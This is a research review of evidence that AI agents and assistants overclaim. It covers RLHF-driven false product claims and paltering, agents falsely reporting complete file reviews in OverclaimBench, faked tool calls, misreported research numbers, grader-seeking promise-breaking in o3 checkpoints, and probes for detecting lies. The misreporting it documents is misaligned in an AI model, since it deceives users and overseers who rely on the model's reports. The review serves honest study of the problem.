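Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increased false claims more when the truth was unknown than when it was unfavourable. This is true in percentage points, with a rise of 64 in the unknown cases and 56 in the unfavourable ones, and it is also true of the odds. But the proportional increase was larger in the unfavourable cases, where false claims became nearly six times as common, compared with about four times in the unknown cases. By any of these measures, false claims increased even when the model had the relevant information.

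To check whether the trained model could still identify the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it about each feature in a multiple-choice format and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated an index that is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The paper therefore attributes most of the change to a weaker link between belief and claim, not to confusion about the products. The index ignores the sign of the relationship, so a model that always stated the opposite of its belief would also score 0.

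Some answers misled by paltering, which means using only true statements to create a false impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while omitting its high risk. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios after RLHF, about as much as unsupported claims did. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each behavior reduced the value of evaluators' decisions. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed.

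These figures are less certain than the ones for product features because a language model labeled the paltering, and people hardly agreed with each other when Liang and colleagues asked them to label the same kinds of language. The model's labels matched those of the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time.

The shopping scenarios and the trained models come from the same earlier project. The effects were smaller in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants, where the misleading habits increased by about 8% to 10%, so much of what the models learned may be specific to selling products. Instructions can also increase unsupported claims without further training. When Liang and colleagues told two commercial models that they served both the user and a company with its own interests, such claims rose by about 26% in each.

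### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete against rivals, which the assistant in the product scenarios did not have. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, each of whom read two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the versions that most of these simulated people preferred. This is close to a policy gradient in which the winning version gets a reward of 1 and the losing version 0. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions.

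El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for claims that departed from the source. The results below are for the second method. The win rate is the percentage of contests the trained model won against the untrained one, minus 50.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
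| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

One of Qwen's social media posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the 78 in the article. A sales pitch described a watch case as having a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description didn't mention. Such cases remained uncommon. Qwen's false posts nearly tripled (the paper reports a rise of 188.6%) but still made up fewer than one in twenty.

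El and Zou's abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise also comes entirely from one of three runs of the check for misleading claims. In the other two, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%.

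False claims can't explain much of the 5.9-point gain in sales either. Training added about 3 misleading pitches per 1,000, which would account for only 0.3 points even if each had turned a certain loss into a win. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as style. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). A simulated audience can therefore teach a model to appeal to real people, but this test didn't measure whether the false claims helped.

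### Where the effect weakens or disappears

Llama's social media posts became more popular but were less often false. El and Zou then replaced the life stories with basic demographic details, such as age, income and education, and repeated the training. The models again became more popular, but false election claims didn't increase on average. Misrepresentation in sales did increase. For Llama, the increase was now clear in all three runs of the check, with the average rising from 2.44% to 3.58% with the second method. How far approval encourages falsehood therefore depends on the particular audience, which may not prefer false claims to true ones.

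*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations* (2025) studied models that respond to dangerous requests with answers that look helpful but are deliberately wrong. It found that preference training had no consistent effect on this behaviour. There is no obvious reason for approval to favour such answers, since a rater who wants a refusal would mark them down, while one who wants the model to comply might mark them up. The finding seems to conflict with the results from the product scenarios, but there the reward favours one particular false claim, such as that a cheap phone has 5G when the buyer hopes it does. The null result is therefore evidence against the broader idea that training on preferences makes models dishonest in general, but not against exaggeration learned from reward.

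### A model that follows its grader

Companies also train models on tasks graded by a program, without using people's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examined stages of such a run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The researchers trained copies of each stage on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned from documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another from documents in which these preferences were swapped. They used documents because a model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

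Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The late-stage model broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. For the early-stage model, the figures were 24% and 40%. The gap between the two conditions was also much larger for the late-stage model in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

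Without any invented documents, the late-stage model broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Learning that finishing was rewarded therefore changed little, perhaps because the model had already learned this in training. When it learned that honesty was rewarded, it almost never broke its promise.

A model late in training might just be better at absorbing new documents. The researchers tested this with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of those others. The trend was clear in some tasks and mixed in others, including ordinary agentic coding.

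This experiment can't show that human approval produces exaggeration, because the rewards came from automatic graders and the broken promises were not inflated claims about finished work. But it complicates before-and-after comparisons. A model that adapts to its grader may exaggerate only when it predicts that exaggeration will be rewarded, so a test it identifies as an honesty test would underestimate how much it exaggerates.

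### From small models to current products

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments that changed the reward and kept the starting model the same. Wen and colleagues trained the same model separately on imperfect and correct rewards. The other approval experiments compare a model before and after training, which shows that training as a whole changed its claims but doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Williams and colleagues come closer to isolating it, because changing which users approved of harmful advice changed which users the assistant gave it to.

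All the models trained on approval had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and most of them learned a single kind of task from a single kind of reward. A company training a leading assistant combines many tasks, automatic checks and safety examples. Automatic checks could give honest reports an advantage they didn't have in these experiments. Safety examples helped little in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but companies may have better ones. A more capable model might exaggerate more or less, since it can do more of the work it claims to have done but can also find better arguments when it hasn't.

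The o3 experiment used a real production run, but o3 is no longer a recent model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also cites some evidence about newer models from Anthropic's documentation. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their output to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader but never mentioned it. None of this measures whether the model's claims about its work became more inflated during training.

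A company could measure how much a reward for being believed increases exaggeration by training two copies of the same model on the same work. It would reward one copy when a reader without access to the logs believed its final report, and the other when its report matched the logs. If the first copy exaggerated more than the second, the difference would be due to the reward. Outside researchers can run this comparison on small open models, but for the largest commercial ones they can usually examine only the finished model.

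## Checks of deployed agents' reports against their records

Outside researchers can still compare a commercial agent's reports with the log of its actions. A coding agent works by calling tools, such as commands that open a file or run a test, and the software around it logs every call and result. If the agent claims in its final message that it read a file, but nothing from that file appears in the log, the claim is false. Researchers don't have to guess what the agent intended or judge the quality of its work, so an agent that does half the job and admits it passes the check.

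A log can't independently verify an agent's report if the agent can edit the log. METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

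### Five reviews that agents could have finished

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a benchmark of long but feasible tasks. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), and plan a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog (519 documents). Each task ended with a one-page brief, and the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The prompts did not encourage agents to hide anything. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest one among the commercial models.

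Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four models with publicly available weights ran in one of those programs, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The coverage test was lenient. A file counted as touched if a tool showed the agent even one line found in no other file, including in a search result. Lines read by subagents, helper agents that a main agent can give part of its work, also counted.

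Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the untouched files. Smyth and colleagues call both outcomes misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of those runs. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files but reported reading all 240 in full.

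| Model | Runs with untouched files | Of those: false claim | Silence | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
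| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

Every model misled in more than half of its incomplete reviews, either by making false claims or by leaving gaps unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false claims, but counting only false claims would overstate its honesty. It often left gaps unmentioned, and it admitted them no more often than Claude Fable 5, which made false claims in nearly three quarters of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it. In one review, it opened 175 of 221 modules and wrote that it had read them all, "not a sample".

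An omission can mislead as much as a false claim, even when everything stated is true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It didn't mention that it had never seen the contents of 85 of the files, since compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Liang and colleagues found the same use of true statements to mislead, called paltering, in shopping assistants.

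The lenient test probably makes the agents look more thorough than they were. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen some of each one but only 57% of the lines overall. The benchmark doesn't count that as a false claim.

The choice of tasks, by contrast, tends to raise the rate. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. The 67.9% therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, not to everything people ask agents to do.

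Software measured which files each agent touched, but another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the wording of each report as a false claim, silence or an admission. When it classified each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times, it gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were between a false claim and silence, so the combined total of 80.4% for those two categories is more reliable than the split between them. Repetition measures only consistency, though, since the model could make the same mistake all eight times.

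### What the unread files contained

Each task included one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the rest, so the false claims did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where defects were harder to detect. But their readers knew that some of the material was unread, while readers who believe the agent checked everything have no reason to look again.

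Some false assurances came from agents that had read the relevant file. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that every step was justified. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page. Comparing the files an agent opened with those it claimed to have read would not reveal this kind of error.

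### Handing the reading to helpers

If agents claim too much because they run out of time or attention, giving them subagents should solve the problem. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. The prompt required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents in half the runs and forbade this in the other half.

Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 runs in each condition, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Delegation may have completed some of the reviews that agents would otherwise have admitted leaving unfinished.

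Delegating work to subagents may separate the agent that writes the report from the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent then depends on its subagents' reports, as a developer depends on the main agent's.

Opus 5 also left files untouched less often when it was forbidden to delegate, in 28 of 100 runs compared with 61 of 100 in the original test. This was surprising because it had never used subagents in the original test, so the ban alone should have changed nothing. But the instruction also told it to carry out all of the work itself. The two sets of runs were separate, but the size of the difference suggests that Opus 5 could have finished many of the reviews it had abandoned.

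### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found 435 usable work reports. One researcher compared each report with the log that preceded it, and another checked the labels. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 57 had three or more such claims.

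This is the best available estimate for everyday use, but it may not hold for company software, because the developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs and worked in public repositories. The figure also counts all unfaithful claims, including those that did not make the agent look better.

Yang and colleagues studied what the claims were like in a different sample, taken from the sessions behind *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded, which left 339 claims they could classify. Some claims fit more than one category.

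| Category | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announces a fix, and the same error returns |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent states a guess about the cause as a fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A "healthy" check belongs to an older version of the program |

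The 69.3% comes from a sample of complaints, so it doesn't prove that errors favor the agent. Users notice when a promised repair fails, but they are much less likely to complain about a repair that the agent forgot to mention. The sample will therefore contain mostly exaggerations even if agents both overstate and understate their work.

The cases are more useful for showing how an exaggeration arises. In OverclaimBench, agents claimed actions they had never taken, whereas agents in the coding sessions had often done what they reported but concluded too much from it. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the work never reached the pull request the user was waiting for. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on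 the next attempt. Such an agent may have seen too little evidence to support its claim but none that contradicted it.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long repairs raised these averages, and the typical case took three messages and under six minutes.

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker from their categories. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample, while the same underlying model caught 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find such claims.

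### Real numbers in the wrong place

A research paper can report hundreds of numbers, and few readers will trace them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen published studies. The benchmark's official judge, a language model, passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators often call such failures fabrication, meaning that the agents invented their results.

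Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 agent submissions by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported an overhead of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

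A program that only searches the files for each number would accept nearly all of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. According to the human labels, 78 of the 85 results it certified were traceable. But most of the results it could not certify were traceable too, so an auditor who treated every uncertified result as false would greatly overcount the agents' errors.

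These labels show misreporting but not how much of it was exaggeration, because they record whether the source was wrong, not whether the mistake improved the result. Some of the judge's findings do suggest exaggeration. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. A handful of examples can't show whether most errors favored the agent, and nobody seems to have counted the errors that made an agent's results look worse.

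The study also gives reason for caution about any benchmark that relies on one model as judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the official instructions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. OverclaimBench's judge answers a much narrower question and is given the list of untouched files, so the results should depend less on which model is the judge.

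### Agents that finish and don't say so

The agents described so far could have checked their own logs. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to judge their success from the view through a robot's camera. Twenty models controlled the simulated robot in 1,000 household tasks, such as finding a lamp and turning it on, and received no feedback on whether an action had worked. The models were supposed to end each task with a report, which software compared with the true state of the simulated house.

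Chen and colleagues gave one score for reaching the goal and another for both reaching it and reporting correctly. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. But Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1% of tasks, and InternVL in only 17.4%. After reaching the goal, InternVL often kept wandering around the house until it ran out of steps.

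A model that had learned only to claim success would not have lost credit this way. Some agents seem to have trouble recognizing when a task is over, which could also lead agents that tend to stop early to claim success falsely.

Other models did report too soon. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, gave a false report in 69.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the agent misread the scene or used "success" as a way to end the task.

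Information did help in some cases. When the software signaled to agents that a path was blocked or an object was out of reach, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But the model didn't get much better at the tasks. Its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and it ran out of steps more often. For GPT-5.4, the same signals reduced false reports by less than 4 points.

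### What developers and evaluators have noticed

Companies now check their own models for overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include scores for "false completion claims" by the Claude 5 generation. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, describes agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and reports more cheating on the hardest tasks. Developers see far more of their models' work than outsiders do and have little reason to invent faults in their own products, so their agreement is some evidence that the problem exists.

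Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, calls it "apparent-success-seeking" when a model tries, across many kinds of task, to look as if it has done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. When he worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models reported on unfinished jobs with long lists of accomplishments and neat checkmarks, and either left out the missing parts or mentioned them in a vague note about limitations. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. If he asked whether the model had completed all of the instructions, it usually said at once that it hadn't, so it is unclear what the model believed when it wrote the report.

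Greenblatt also used other AI agents as reviewers. The write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that the agent had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact form of cheating. Runs that cheated and oversold their results looked better even though they achieved less. A company that used reviewers like these to assign rewards in training would reward overselling.

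Greenblatt wrote the essay to dispute the view, which he attributes to many people and especially to employees of AI companies, that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. They may disagree partly because they use the models differently. Greenblatt gives agents very hard tasks, often outside ordinary software engineering, and leaves them to work alone for long periods. He expects far fewer problems for someone who works closely with an agent on routine code.

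Some people told him that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding program. OverclaimBench, which tested newer models, only partly supports that view. The three GPT models running in Codex made explicit false claims in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews, compared with 65.1% for the three Claude models. But when failures to disclose that a review was incomplete are also counted, the GPT models' reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews, compared with 73.0% for the Claude models.

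In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a 70% or so chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, at least for work like his. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks where even experts struggle to check the answer. The OverclaimBench results came a few months later and used different tasks, so they can't show whether his forecast was right. But the benchmark involves reviewing a folder of files, which is much easier to check than the work he was most worried about.

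### Four explanations for the same false report

Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded agents for making their work look finished. The strongest evidence from a deployed system is OpenAI's own account of o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed the model's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could see the rewards, but its account covers only one model.

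Smyth and colleagues suggest that false reports of success could also arise without anyone having rewarded a false claim. If the training tasks were easy enough for the model to finish every time, its reports of success would all have been true, and training could not have taught it the difference between finishing a task and saying that it had. Its habit of reporting success would cause trouble only later, when a user gave it a review long enough that it might give up partway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because a goal that worked in training leads to the wrong behavior in new conditions.

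Models may also have learned the habit from human writing. Reviewers who sign off on a document usually write that they have read it, and rarely list the pages they skipped. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* already tended to report good news before RLHF, so imitation or some other part of its earlier training probably contributed to that tendency.

The last possibility is that agents lose track of what they have done. This fits some of Greenblatt's observations, since Opus 4.5 tended to stop just before it ran out of context. It fits OverclaimBench much less well. The files for the security audit took up less than 4% of the smallest context window, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and claimed to have read the full source. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of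 it, whereas forgetting should mostly affect agents with only a few files left. In the research papers, longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the association disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the task.

The explanations can also combine. Training can reward false claims only once an agent makes some. Imitation could produce the first ones, and reward could then make them common.

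As a possible remedy, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still misled in nearly all of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can test the same models without it. It may have taught them to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped halfway through a tedious one.

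### Comparing checkpoints

A developer could separate the explanations with checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves at different stages of training. It would give each checkpoint the log of the same unfinished review and ask for the final report. If each checkpoint did its own review instead, a later one might make fewer false claims simply because it finished more of the work. The explanations predict different results:

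| Explanation | False claims before reinforcement learning | After it | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for looking finished | Less common | More common | Training records contain false claims that earned high rewards |
| Claims that were always true in training | Less common | More common | Training records contain almost no false claims |
| Imitation of human reports | Already common | Little change | Models trained only on human text make them too |
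| Lost context | Common when the log is long | Common when the log is long | A list of unopened files at the end of the log removes most of them |

The checkpoints alone can't distinguish the first two explanations, since both predict that false claims become more common during reinforcement learning. To tell them apart, someone would have to search the training records for false reports and see how the grader scored them. Retraining with a grader that compares reports with the log could then confirm the answer. This should make false claims rarer if reward had produced them, but the grader would have nothing to correct if the model had never made a false claim in training.

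The o3 study of reward-seeking shows that developers can share checkpoints with outside researchers, and vetted safety researchers can get OverclaimBench's tasks on request.

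## What a model holds true when it misreports

Checking a report against the log can reveal that the report is false, but not what the agent believed when it wrote it. Suppose the assistant that repaired six of ten tests claims that all ten pass. It may have counted the four failures correctly and stated a known falsehood. It may have made an error in reading the log and counted ten passes. Or it may be indifferent to the truth and write "all ten pass" after almost any long repair, whatever the log contains. Giving the agent a reason to report the right number is enough if it already has that number, but an agent that misread the log has to get better at reading it.

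Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense, so they use working definitions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) treat a statement as something the model believes if the model's context contains clear evidence for it, if the model affirms it once nobody is pressing it to say otherwise, or if the model needed to take it as true to do well in training. By the first criterion, an assistant that sees an error from a booking tool and then confirms the booking counts as having stated a known falsehood. This criterion is convenient for labelling data, but an agent can have evidence in its context without using it, like the agents that read a faulty proof and restated the bad step in its correct form.

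### Asking again without the pressure

One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has nothing to gain from a false answer. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 test cases around checkable facts, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In each case, they give the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by having it write on behalf of someone who would benefit. They also ask for the fact three times in separate, neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers disagree, they record the model as having no belief and don't count its statement as a lie.

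Another language model then converts each answer into a value, and a program compares the values. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, and as a mistake if both are wrong in the same way. The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

Of the ten models in the paper's main ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power got more facts right (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). This pattern may apply to newer models better than the percentages do.

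MASK counts only explicit contradictions, so it would miss an agent that doesn't mention a gap in its work. It also uses prompts to pressure models into lying, whereas a coding agent that has learned to exaggerate may do so without such a prompt.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that all of these contradictions are lies. In one MASK case, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks whether its documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer reads like a thriller, describing the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice before assuring the President that the documents were safe. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that thinks it is writing fiction may contradict what it knows without trying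 to misinform anyone.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they instead used a MASK prompt and then told Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. They suspect that the plain statement "You are Qwen" changed what the model believed about itself. If so, comparing its answer after that statement with its answer in a neutral conversation would label a sincere mistake as a lie.

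To ask the neutral question about an agent's work report, a researcher would have to include the log, because that is where the agent's knowledge of its own work is. The researcher could give a fresh copy of the agent the same log and ask which files it never opened. A correct answer would show that the agent could find the gap, but not that it had noticed the gap when it wrote the report, because the question prompts it to look. Greenblatt's models usually admitted unfinished work as soon as he asked, but they too may have been checking for the first time.

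Researchers can also try to make the model more honest and see whether its answer changes. Anthropic tested techniques for this on models that state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and further training on data that discourages deception worked best. If an agent's report became accurate after one of these techniques was used, the information must have been available to it, though the technique might also have made it check more carefully.

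### Asking the model whether it lied

After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues took it out of its assigned role and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that many of the contradictions were known falsehoods, at least for that model.

But a model asked about an earlier answer may no longer have the reasoning behind it. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the standard software for two of the model families they studied, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation by default. The model then has to infer from the visible text why it gave that answer, much as an outside reader would. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* points out that models don't confess to behavior they don't know is wrong, so training a model to confess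 doesn't remove this limit.

### What a probe measures

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive responses. If the score also separates lies from honest answers in new examples, the activations contain some information that distinguishes the two.

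That information need not be a belief. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common kind of deception probe gets its examples. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the start of a factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the...". They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the finished sentence is true. The probe learns to tell the two instructions apart, and they hope the difference reflects an intention to deceive. It may also reflect the difference between stating facts and acting a part, and earlier studies found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

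The usual measure of a probe, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. On one part of MASK, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an AUC of 0.374, meaning it gave the honest answer the higher score in about 63% of pairs. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. A low deception score from one probe is therefore weak evidence that a model believed what it said.

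A probe with a high AUC can still miss most lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.979 for spotting agents that falsified something. It caught 56.8% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of what the agents had done. The result shows that a second model can pick up signs of falsification from a transcript, but it doesn't show what Gemini believed.

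How many deceptive responses a probe catches depends as much on its threshold as on the probe itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported an influential probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

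### Models trained to lie

Exaggeration learned from reward is a trained habit, so a detector that works only on models following an instruction to lie may miss it. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model may still know that this is false, it may have come to believe it, or it may have learned the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they claimed.

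The researchers therefore trained 13 models and kept only responses whose written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. Some of these models treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief affected more than the trained denials, they asked the models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. On tasks like this, models trained from one base model behaved consistently with the hidden belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%.

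The researchers then compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

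The first probe's performance collapsed partly because the researchers had set its cut-off on ordinary answers, which put it in the wrong place for the trained liars. Its AUC on those models was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, did much better with larger probes that read many layers and tokens at once. Their 163,016 training transcripts included assistants misrepresenting their own earlier tool calls. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one new one, asking each model about a hidden goal it had or one it lacked. Their most flexible probe had an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. For the two models with beliefs about gender, its AUCs were 0.81 and 0.83. The comparison with the earlier results is rough, because Hollinsworth and colleagues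 kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's reasoning.

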